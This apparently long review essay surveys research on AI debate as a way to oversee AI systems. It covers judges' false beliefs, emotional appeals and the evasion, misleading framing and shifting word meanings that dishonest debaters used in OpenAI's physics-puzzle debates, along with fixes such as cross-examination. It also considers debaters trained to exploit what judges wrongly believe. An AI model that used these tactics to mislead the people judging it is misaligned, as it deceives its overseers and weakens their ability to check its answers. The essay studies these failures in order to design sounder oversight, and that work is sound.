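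The more confident judges were in a wrong answer, the harder they were to correct. Debate changed the minds of 61.5% of initially wrong judges with low initial confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. These results are evidence against the most pessimistic answer to the 2018 question, that no argument would work, but two thirds of the judges who began highly confident in a wrong answer still gave the win to the wrong side.

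### Judges who mostly start out wrong

Few claims about COVID-19 are new to people, so some judges may have known the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions about ten less familiar subjects in science and technology, with 507 people across five experiments. About half the judges in each experiment held a false general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. They then chose between two specific statements, one of which fitted the false belief. Each judge saw only one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words.

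Judges who saw a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, a statistically significant gain, while those who talked to a lone consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so some of its gain may be recovery from unlucky guesses, but it also finished higher. Because the debate group started below chance, this experiment matches the 2018 worry more closely than the COVID-19 experiment does. An accuracy of 57.6% is still low for a signal that would train a system to be honest.

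Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carried over to related questions. Some judges watched a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question they had seen debated. This suggests that debate changed the underlying belief, though the result was not significantly better than chance.

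### Judges who trust the AI

A judge may have prior beliefs about the system rather than the question. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias* by telling people that a chatbot was correct most of the time but not always. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had earlier answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read one argument for each answer.

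Recchia and colleagues found that people who had not read the paired arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, about as often as the model. The paired arguments made people less likely to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In DeepMind's earlier experiments, too, hearing the other side helped mainly when the model was wrong.

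In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 such questions each and let them check GPT-4's answers online. One group also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them find errors. The researchers reported that this help brought no overall advantage, and that people in both groups became more confident in the system's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is evidence that looking for more information doesn't by itself remove the bias. The experiment is weak evidence about debate, because nobody argued for the other answer, and the researchers warned against applying their null results to stronger methods.

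### Five remedies

Irving and colleagues suggested five ways to deal with judges who fall below the threshold. Later experiments provide some evidence on most of them.

A majority vote of randomly chosen judges may be better than one verdict. Voting helps when judges make mistakes independently, but it makes shared mistakes worse. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, as happens with a popular falsehood, the majority is right 35% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of groups of people who voted rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after debate, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers weighted votes by confidence. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after debate, so simple voting added only about one point, weighted voting added about four,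 and discussion among the judges added nothing.

Developers could give more weight to people who judge well. Irving and colleagues cited Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who found in 1997 that cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias, and Donna Torrens, who in 1999 linked freedom from the bias to skill at thinking of alternative versions of the premises. Askell hoped to find or train "Superjudges", like the superforecasters who predict events unusually well. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, however, reasoning tests were poor predictors of accuracy. Numeracy correlated with accuracy at 0.25 and syllogistic reasoning at 0.15, so they accounted for about 6% and 2% of the differences in accuracy between people. Two other reasoning tests showed no significant relation.

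**Better conditions and instructions.** According to the 2018 paper, Dan Kahan had found that people can score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them towards knowledge instead of belief. Two studies had found that time pressure affects belief bias, and a third had not. Vinod Goel and Oshin Vartanian had found less bias in people with strong negative emotions, which Irving and colleagues called somewhat counterintuitive. These findings came from reasoning tasks, not debates. Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies, but this had no significant effect on accuracy.

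If people judge certain questions badly, it may be enough to identify those questions and leave them out. One way is to keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure of. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but they discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts. Filtering by confidence is a doubtful safeguard against belief bias, since a judge with a firmly held false belief may also be very confident. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were most overconfident when their stated confidence was above 80%.

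Judges may improve with teaching or practice, but the evidence for this is the thinnest. In Recchia's first experiment, all participants took a tutorial on how to question the model, spending a median of 18 minutes on it, and still did not outperform the model. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so the tutorial may have helped somewhat. A short tutorial is also a poor substitute for months of practice with feedback.

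### AI judges and implanted beliefs

In most training debates, a model stands in for the human judges. It may learn the biases of the people it imitates, and debaters could then practise exploiting those biases far more often than they could with any person.

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a true or false general belief through their instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate strengthened whatever belief it had. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. A lone consultant instead raised its accuracy with false beliefs from 11% to 21%. Among the other judges given false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

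The results for the first two models resemble the amplification that Irving and colleagues feared. But the instructions asked each judge to respond from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some judges may have been playing the role rather than weighing the arguments badly. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a profile.

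*Grounded but Not Immune*, a separate study by Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), shows that a short-cut as simple as a false note can give AI judges a damaging prior. The judges could use tools to check another AI system's work. Before they began, they received a false note that was presented as coming from an authority and contained no relevant evidence. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that would otherwise have been correct, even though the judges went on to collect decisive evidence. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it. The figure does not carry over directly to debate, where an opponent could object to such a note.

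### A protocol that expects human error

By 2025 Irving had moved from improving judges to designing debates that tolerate their mistakes. His proposal appears in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Random mistakes can be managed by asking more people or asking again, but systematic mistakes remain however often one asks, so a safe argument has to avoid depending on them.

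The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of the questions they might be asked, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a statement and Bob tries to defeat it. Before the argument, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a share ε of the questions as unreliable. Whenever a human answers a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still succeed despite errors on any set of questions Bob could mark.

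If Alice's whole case for the goldfish depends on a human's opinion about one experiment, Bob can mark that question, reverse the answer and win. Alice therefore needs enough independent support for her case that Bob cannot mark all of it. These rules stop a debater from winning by relying on one widely held mistake.

It is hard to decide which set of questions ε refers to. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer them towards that 1%. Irving acknowledged this, and noted that a low error rate on ordinary questions would then not make the system safe. He suggested having a frozen copy of Bob apply the marking rule, so that others could sample questions and check that it did not reject too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

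A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when the true answers are unknown. A respondent said that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, though the respondent admitted this option "isn't amazing". The commenter also worried that the questions relevant to one debate might be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could mark every one of them, leaving Alice unable to prove anything. So a protocol strict enough to neutralise a shared false belief may also block true conclusions.

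### Debaters that know what the judge believes

None of the experiments on prior beliefs used debaters trained on biased judges. Rahman and colleagues prompted an ordinary GPT-4o, and Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judges believed. Carro's group accepted that their results concern average cases, whereas a trained debater would look for the worst ones. The position paper *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more generally, but without data, that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

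Debate can make judges more accurate on average and still reward debaters for defending falsehoods. In the COVID-19 debates, mainstream judges became more accurate overall, but about 57% of those who began wrong stayed wrong. Suppose a debater could predict which falsehoods its judge believed. If judges kept those beliefs at the same rate, the debater would win more often by defending the falsehoods than by correcting them. It would then lie only on questions that people commonly get wrong, where they most need help.

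The 2018 argument is testable because it concerns a bias that researchers can measure and includes the conditions under which debaters' efforts to influence that bias would do harm. The human results favour debate on average, but they don't show that honesty is the better strategy when the judge holds a false belief. Researchers could test this by recording people's false beliefs, training debaters on those people's verdicts, and letting the debaters choose their own answers. The warning would be right if the debaters increasingly opened with the judges' false beliefs, and wrong, at least for debaters and judges of that kind, if they learned to contradict those beliefs and win.

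## Emotional appeals and the comparison with human debates

In courts, parliaments and school debates, a skilled speaker sometimes wins with the weaker case. Many readers of the 2018 proposal worried that the same would happen in AI debates. They reasoned that if moving stories and a confident manner win arguments among people, training systems to win will make them good at both. This argument assumes that rhetoric sways human judges, which few people would deny. It also assumes that debate training resembles human debate closely enough to share its faults, and most of the early discussion was about this second assumption.

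### The point that survives

Irving and colleagues hoped that at equilibrium debaters would convince judges through subtle arguments and counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship". To encourage this, they suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour whenever the other debater exposes it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. A judge might rule against a debater for misleading her about Alaska while still not knowing whether Alaska is the better destination.

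They also described a case where a judge may find this hard. Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one less convincing point. Alice shows that the less convincing point was misleading, but the judge is still tempted to believe the emotionally convincing one.

Suppose a mother is judging a debate about whether her family should go to Alaska or Bali. Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Bob tells her about a boy killed by a bear on an Alaskan trail, and adds that most hotels in Alaska close in July. Alice shows her the hotels' July prices. Bob should lose, because he made a misleading claim and Alice caught him. But the mother is still picturing the boy, so she chooses Bali.

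The story about the boy and the bear may well be true, but it misleads because bear attacks are too rare to affect the choice, and it takes statistics to show that. Emotion alone doesn't make an appeal manipulative. If a volcano were erupting in Bali, a frightening description of it would be moving and relevant. The bear story is manipulative because Bob could find one like it about almost any destination, safe or dangerous.

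### One flaw is enough

In competitive debating, speakers lose marks if they leave an opponent's argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues dropped this rule. In their game, a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of an opponent's arguments, however many the opponent makes. The debate can then stay short, because the debaters pursue the most contested point and ignore the rest. Irving and colleagues thought judges might find this unintuitive and need explicit instructions.

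The change removes one reward for flooding an opponent with arguments, but it leaves emotional appeals unanswered. Alice will usually attack whichever claim is easiest to disprove, in this case the one about the hotels, so the mother never hears what is wrong with the bear story. This does no harm if the mother follows her instructions, but if she treats silence as agreement, as people do in ordinary debates, Bob benefits from the story Alice ignored. Alice might learn from earlier defeats to attack the story instead, but then she gives up an easy proof for a harder one.

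The rule can also disadvantage an honest debater whose case rests on many modest pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice gives ten independent reasons for choosing Alaska, each 90% likely to be correct. The chance that all ten are correct is about 35%, so Bob can usually find a real mistake even though her case is strong. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it. They wanted to test this in experiments before relying on it, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

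Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes on LessWrong, raised a problem with this remedy in the May 2018 discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues. Dai argued that even a well-calibrated Alice, with limited time to think, will be overconfident about some points and underconfident about others. Bob can pick half of her points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the one she overstated most. Alice could reply that she did as well as her resources allowed, but the judge would then need a standard for good reasoning with limited resources. Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix the problem.

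Unless someone changes the incentives, debaters have a reason to prefer one vivid argument to ten careful ones, because the vivid argument gives an opponent less to attack. An honest debater can also use a vivid argument, but only when one happens to support the truth.

### Why companies don't choose suppliers this way

Wei Dai also asked whether this kind of debate would be useful among people. For example, could a company have two potential suppliers debate each other and buy from the winner? Wei Dai asked why nobody had done this before if it would work, and what makes AI systems different if it wouldn't. This was a good challenge, because a method that reliably exposed bad arguments would be worth money to any buyer.

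Irving replied that people often use adversarial debate but tend to design it badly, with lawyers writing the rules for legal debates and tenured professors writing them for academic ones. He thought it sensible to expect that researchers could do better. He blamed the rules but gave no example of one that had led people to a wrong conclusion. Better rules may be enough if human debates fail because the participants designed them for their own benefit, but they will help much less if debates fail because listeners enjoy a good story.

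Christiano thought that much of what companies do already looks like debate, since competing suppliers may make pitches and criticise each other's. He believed that people could probably run much better debates, but that this would be a hard project with modest gains. Institutions have problems of their own, and whoever paid to develop a better method would share the benefits with everyone else. Wei Dai answered that suppliers usually don't see each other's pitches, and that letting them do so might make it easier for them to collude and raise prices, in which case they would no longer be playing a zero-sum game.

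Another commenter argued that private information encourages dishonesty. If a supplier claims that its product is "made out of baby unicorns", its rival can't refute this without knowing how the product is made, so both suppliers have an incentive to give the most dishonest account of whatever only they know. AI debaters presumably work from the same public information, but the commenter noted that computation can create private information. Alice could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, and her opponent Bob would have no time to repeat it.

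Private information could instead explain some failures of human debate. A smooth salesman may win because nobody in the room can check his claims, and his charm may matter little. Debate training would remove part of that advantage by giving both sides the same documents.

Christiano also considered eloquence. Among people, one side may be cleverer or "a smoother talker", and such differences can outweigh the benefit of being honest. He hoped that self-play would even this out, but didn't consider that a large advantage, because a model will in practice be better at arguing some sides of a question than others. For emotional appeals, this means that even if two copies of a model are equally eloquent, the one defending a false answer has an advantage if that answer lends itself better to a moving story.

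The fact that companies don't hold debates between suppliers is weak evidence about whether AI debate would work. They might avoid such debates because rhetoric would decide them, or because they fear collusion, can't verify the claims, or don't think the gain is worth the trouble. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run supplier debates and compare the resulting purchases with those made in the usual way, which nobody in the discussion proposed.

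### What courts do about rhetoric

Irving and colleagues considered legal argument an especially useful comparison because expert witnesses explain technical details to judges and jurors who know nothing about the subject. They thought understanding when legal arguments lead to the truth would help in designing AI debates.

Courts restrict some evidence as well as letting lawyers rebut it. In the United States, the Federal Rules of Evidence generally admit relevant evidence, but Rule 403 lets a court exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice, of confusing the issues or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Other rules limit the use of a person's character or past convictions. The opposing lawyer could tell the jury that an old conviction proves nothing about the present charge, but the limits suggest that lawmakers did not trust that reply to undo the damage.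 This gives some support to the worry about the bear story. However, it is evidence of what lawmakers believed rather than a measurement of how juries respond, and the rules also serve purposes other than finding the truth.

In debate training, a mediator could remove prejudicial statements before the judge sees them, or developers could train the debaters not to make them. Either way, someone has to decide which statements are prejudicial, and a trained debater would keep looking for appeals that the mediator lets through. A mediator could also remove a frightening but relevant description of a volcano.

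### Ngo's case for optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote in January 2021 that he had first thought AI debate impractical because human debates aren't very good at reaching the truth, but had since come to think the comparison misleading. In his view, an audience can learn little from one exchange between two people about the other exchanges they might have had, because human debaters aren't clever enough to have considered the rest. The audience therefore can't sensibly treat one small mistake as decisive, so debaters are rarely punished for minor errors, and the errors build up.

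Ngo instead compared AI debate to a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. Mistakes are then much more likely to be deliberate, so the judge has better grounds for ruling against whoever makes one. He accepted that strict judging would sometimes punish an honest debater for an accidental mistake, but AI systems can repeat a debate many times, which should reduce the effect of luck.

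This is a strong answer to the claim that AI debaters must be as careless with facts as human ones, but it is weaker against emotional appeals. A team of experts could help Bob find a more moving story as easily as help Alice find the statistics. Repeating the debate doesn't help much either, because a mother frightened by the bear story will probably be frightened by it every time.

A commenter on Ngo's post questioned the comparison with Go that supports his argument. People know the rules of Go and can count the score, so they only need help searching through the possible moves. Applying the same method to moral arguments assumes that people can already recognise a good argument. An emotional appeal might change how the judge hears everything that follows, whereas no stone in Go can rearrange the board so that the opponent is unable to win. Someone replied by asking whether developers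 could instead train debate systems on physics or mathematics, and eventually ask them for a provably secure way to align AI. The commenter answered that defining alignment is itself a moral question. Even if people agreed on a definition in words and used debate only to check whether a particular AI met it, the commenter thought that some way of arguing might still win by what people would consider cheating.

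Ngo also drew on Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that human reasoning developed mainly for justifying ourselves to others, persuading them and evaluating their arguments. If so, reasoning developed among people trying to win arguments, which may explain faults such as overconfidence in one's own claims. Yet people can reason well about complex scientific subjects, which Ngo took as a sign that AI debate could lead towards the truth even if its incentives were somewhat wrong. He added that preventing a catastrophe requires only enough truth to detect the danger, which should be easier than settling every subtle question.

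Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody gains from making a new kind of argument unless it can already sway listeners, so something other than winning must have made it useful to recognise good arguments. Ngo replied that he had not meant that reasoning was arbitrary, and edited his summary to say that listeners also try to tell better arguments from worse ones. This correction slightly weakens the case for optimism. If people learned to recognise good arguments partly because it helped them deal with the world, it is less clear that debate explains the success of human reasoning.

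Ngo also wrote that people tried for thousands of years to make progress through debate but gained little knowledge outside mathematics until they began to rely on empirical predictions as well. He suggested letting AI debaters make such predictions. This might work well against rhetoric, because a judge can see when a forecast is wrong, however eloquent the debater. But it would help only when a question has an observable result and the judge can wait for it.

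### A prediction that could fail

The early texts left the warning about rhetoric very vague. The 2018 paper didn't say what Bob's emotional point was, how convincing it was, or whether Alice had a good answer to it. Wei Dai and those who replied to him discussed incentives and information more than appeals to emotion, and Ngo wrote mostly about factual errors. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that only experiments could resolve the uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias, but they made this call in general terms and didn't specify which result would show that debate is unsafe.

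The warning can be tested if it predicts that emotional wording raises the win rate of false answers more than that of true ones. Researchers could write a plain and an emotional version of each side's speeches, with the same facts and rebuttals in both, and show each judge one of the four possible pairings.

| Honest side | Dishonest side | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 70% |
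| emotional | plain | 76% |
| plain | emotional | 58% |
| emotional | emotional | 65% |

Here emotional wording raises the honest side's win rate by 6 percentage points and the dishonest side's by 12. Each side gains by using it whatever the other does, so training would push both towards it, and the honest side would win 65% of debates instead of 70%. That result would support the warning. If the honest side won at least as often when both sides used emotional wording as when neither did, that would count against the warning, at least for those judges, questions and appeals.

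A second experiment could test the case from the 2018 paper. Bob makes a weak point and a strong one, and Alice exposes the weak one. Half of the judges read the strong point in emotional language and half in plain language. If Bob wins more often with the emotional version, the emotional language is keeping judges from penalizing him as they should. Explicitly telling some judges that one exposed flaw is enough for Bob to lose would show whether the remedy proposed in 2018 works.

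### What existing experiments suggest about style

The experiments that ranked debaters by strength measured overall skill at winning and did not separate the use of emotional language from other debating skills. Still, a few earlier results are relevant.

In the debates at New York University, most of the participants were university debaters and judges were still usually right, which is some evidence against the claim that practised speakers mislead judges. But the questions were about science fiction stories, which gave debaters little chance to exploit judges' fears. The claims about COVID-19 were closer to judges' concerns, and there too judges became more accurate after debate, though nobody had trained those debaters to win.

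The critics can cite Khan and colleagues' finding that free prose helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. It isn't clear how much of this effect came from rhetoric, because free prose also lets debaters make false claims about the story. Khan and colleagues' model judges preferred long arguments, which is a clearer case of style affecting a verdict, but length is not an emotional appeal, and human judges may not share the preference.

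Experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade someone without an opponent are only indirect evidence about debate. In a debate, both sides can use the same emotional style, and the effects may cancel out. The opponent can also point out an emotional appeal, which may weaken it or turn the judge against the debater who made it. When the subject is a political opinion with no agreed answer, a change of mind doesn't show whether the style works better for falsehoods than for truths. Such experiments can still identify which appeals are strong enough to be worth testing in debates.

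Emotional appeals may be more directly relevant after training, when the system answers users with no opponent present. An opening answer alone leaves little room for a story about a bear. If a developer let the system go on to explain its answer, it could tell the story, and the user would hear it without Alice's reply.

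## Evasion, framing and the judge's limited attention

Even a judge who is unprejudiced and unmoved by emotional appeals can lose track of a debate. If she can't remember which objections a debater has answered, the debater can stop answering them. This was only a conjecture in 2018, but within two years researchers at OpenAI had observed it in their own experiments.

### Following a debate three statements at a time

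Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 whether people would understand the debates. They imagined two systems, Alice and Bob, arguing over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows easily from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters have to narrow the dispute until only one step of logic remains.

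The judge may be able to check the disputed step without understanding its subject. Suppose the debaters agree that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can still see that Alice is wrong. Alice also can't keep retreating to other statements, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake is.

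Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a flawed step that looks logical, and the opponent might miss it.

Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory she could still judge well, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move and then the final score. But a Go board shows nearly everything that matters about the earlier moves, while the latest statement in an argument does not. If a debater uses a word in one sense in statement 10 and another in statement 90, the judge never sees both uses together. Irving and colleagues thought such judges might well make more errors, and left the question to experiment. They added that it would be fine if debates failed because a debater honestly admitted ignorance, but that successful lies could be disastrous.

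### Cats, dogs and invented facts

OpenAI's prototype website let people try a simple version of the game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters talk to the judge and draw rectangles on the photograph, which the judge sees against a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game. Irving and colleagues thought this limit hardly mattered, because a debater can describe a pixel's colour in words, and if the description is a lie, the other debater can reveal that pixel to prove it.

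In their example, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each of Bob's lies has to fit the facts around it, and the debate narrows until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

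The LessWrong reader who played this game several times in May 2018 found that the judge could not always check an honest argument. In one game the player was honestly arguing for a cat and pointed to its tortoiseshell coat, which dogs can't have. The argument was sound, but a judge who knew little about animals had to take it on trust. The player realised that a confident liar could invent similar facts, and that no pixel would disprove them, because a pixel can't show what dogs in general look like.

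Small lies were also hard to punish. If a liar calls a light grey pixel medium grey, revealing it proves little to a judge who can't see its surroundings, and the honest player may want to save the reveal to expose a bigger lie. In one game, a player revealed a dark grey pixel as part of the animal's pupil, and the opponent revealed a nearly black one beside it. The players disagreed about what the colour meant, though neither had lied about a colour.

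The player also worried that a liar could give five separate reasons for "dog" and the honest side could disprove perhaps one. That would be enough if the judge followed the rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate, but a judge who added up the reasons instead would still count four for "dog".

Another reader replied that debaters should give exact colour values and that judges could rule against anyone who offered subjective impressions, which would deal with the grey pixels. The same reader accepted that a judge needs some expertise to settle a dispute over what follows from the facts, although an honest debater could sometimes point to a textbook.

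Despite all this, the player became more optimistic about debate. When everyone had to talk quickly, the honest side could point out the eyes, nose and paws at once, while the liar had to check each lie for consequences. But the player suspected that much of the success came from the game being so simple. These were a few informal games with no published win rates, so they are more useful for identifying tactics to look for than for judging how often those tactics work.

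### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving looked for such failures more systematically. They described their problem as how to pay experts. If a layperson hires a physicist and pays for answers according to how good they look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and wrong ones. They wanted rules under which correct answers would earn the most. They thought that if no rules could do this for human experts, training superhuman systems to behave well would probably be difficult too.

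At first, debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The plan was to have paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge the transcripts, and to compare their accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one.

The team gave up this plan partly because workers tried to finish as fast as possible, even after being screened for ability, and partly because the researchers suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters. They switched to better judges who could do so, but the debates still didn't work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on them.

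This result matters more than the trouble with hurried workers, because an hour of careful attention should have solved the problem if haste were the only cause. The team concluded that the rules were at fault because they did not let the honest debater force the discussion onto the flaw in the opponent's argument.

Barnes and colleagues then aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted everyone taking part to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. This target was quicker to check than a statistical comparison with baselines, so the team could change the rules and retest sooner.

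The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and becomes that much water when it melts. The bubble doesn't change this, because air weighs almost nothing.

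Good questions were hard to find. The team had trouble with one about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could find a compelling explanation of why. In other cases, the researchers tried to write a dishonest argument and found that the question was so vague that the "wrong" answer was reasonable.

### How the dishonest debaters escaped

The simplest tactic was to avoid answering. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice were denser in some places than others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "the density varying" meant, then asked a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges found it hard to remember which objections a debater had answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

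Barnes explained to Filan in 2021 that a listener who hears two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake doesn't know which claim to investigate, however closely she follows their words. The debaters know which mistake is real, but in a free discussion nothing makes the dishonest one help her find it.

A dishonest debater could also control how the judge thought about the problem by dividing it up in the wrong way and then making only true claims. In the ice cube problem, the debater might say that the bubble takes up space below the waterline, that the air escapes when the ice melts, and that the water must therefore fall to fill the gap. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because the meltwater, including water from the ice above the surface, exactly fills the space that the ice and bubble had taken up below the surface. An honest debater who spends the whole debate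 attacking this framing never gets to offer a better one, and Barnes and colleagues found that debates seemed to go worse when this happened.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised the related concern that attacking and defending are not equally easy in competitive policy debate. The team therefore wanted both debaters to move at the same time, and each to present their own case as well as attack the other's.

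When the researchers tried to make debaters commit to specific claims, they found that dishonest debaters changed the meaning of their words. One argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume it takes up below the waterline) increases, so the water spills over. This argument depends on what counts as the iceberg.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would the water rise? |
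|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

If the honest debater disputed the first half of the argument, the dishonest one claimed to have meant the ice alone, and if the honest debater disputed the second half, the dishonest one claimed to have meant the ice and the air. Each reply made sense by itself. To expose the trick, the honest debater had to show the judge both halves together and explain the difference in very few words, and this did not work reliably. The judge couldn't just rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because the honest debater was bound to be ambiguous too in so little space.

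### Counting the primes up to 20

The team's first fix was recursion, in which the debaters pick one disputed claim and the next round covers only that claim. Irving and colleagues had used the same idea in 2018 to show how a judge could check a count of prime numbers that was far too long for her to do herself. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are up to some large number and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 halvings.

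Barnes and colleagues used a smaller count to show why recursion isn't enough. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). To support this, the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four, and the next round is about that count.

The dishonest debater now says that there are three primes up to 5, and two between 5 and 10. The first claim is correct. The second is correct only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. The dishonest debater can say that the range includes 5 if the honest one objects that 7 is the only prime in it, and that the range excludes 5 if the honest one objects to the double counting.

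Cross-examination removes this choice. Before deciding which objection to make, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy dates from the moment the opponent wrote the claim, so its answer can't depend on which reading later proves convenient. In the team's example, the copy answers that the range covers numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then disputes the second count and quotes this answer. The judge only has to decide whether 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 include one prime or two.

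If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the double counting. If the copy gave different answers at different times, the honest debater could ask repeatedly and show the judge a contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes an exchange from it.

### The repaired rules

Under the full rules, each debater supports a position with two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters, then objects to the other's argument. Each debater either accepts or disputes the objection they receive. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so she can accept whatever both agree on and rule against a debater if the other catches them in a lie.

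Somebody has to choose which objection to pursue. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest side choose. Barnes later described to Filan a different rule, in which either debater can choose by giving up a small part of their score. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice deducts 0.1. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach a real flaw wins and ends with 0.6. A dishonest debater who makes four choices loses 0.4 and finds no flaw, because the honest argument has none.

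In the complexity-theory analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. The proof assumes that each debater can predict how copies of the other will answer. A commenter on LessWrong doubted this because a copy arguing the opposite side might spend all its effort on its own case. The reply was that the two debaters could share their internal computations, but that such details were still uncertain.

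Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested going back to an earlier point in the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side, which depends on good faith. They also proposed teams of two, in which one member debates while the other waits outside. The member outside then answers the disputed question using only the notes made up to that point. The other team's partner tries to guess which answer came from the person outside, and wins the debate by guessing correctly. They hadn't tested this version, and a commenter quickly pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always issue a challenge.

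Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they reported no accuracy figure for the new rules. The argument that cross-examination stops debaters from shifting their meaning is convincing, but a reader in 2020 could not have told whether judges using it reached the 90% target in ten minutes. By April 2021, Barnes thought rule changes had fixed the problems of ambiguity and of debates that missed the point, though not the problem of arguments too large for either debater to find the flaw.

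### Judges who hurried

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested 194 Mechanical Turk workers as judges. They had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers about a story of some 5,000 words. Each judge worked under three conditions but never judged the same question twice. In the first condition, judges saw only the story. In the second, they also saw short quotations that a hired writer had picked to support each answer. The third added a written argument for each answer. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger one when that answer was wrong.

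Quotations helped workers answer correctly, but adding arguments did not help further. On the half or so of the questions whose wrong answers looked most tempting by two measures, workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

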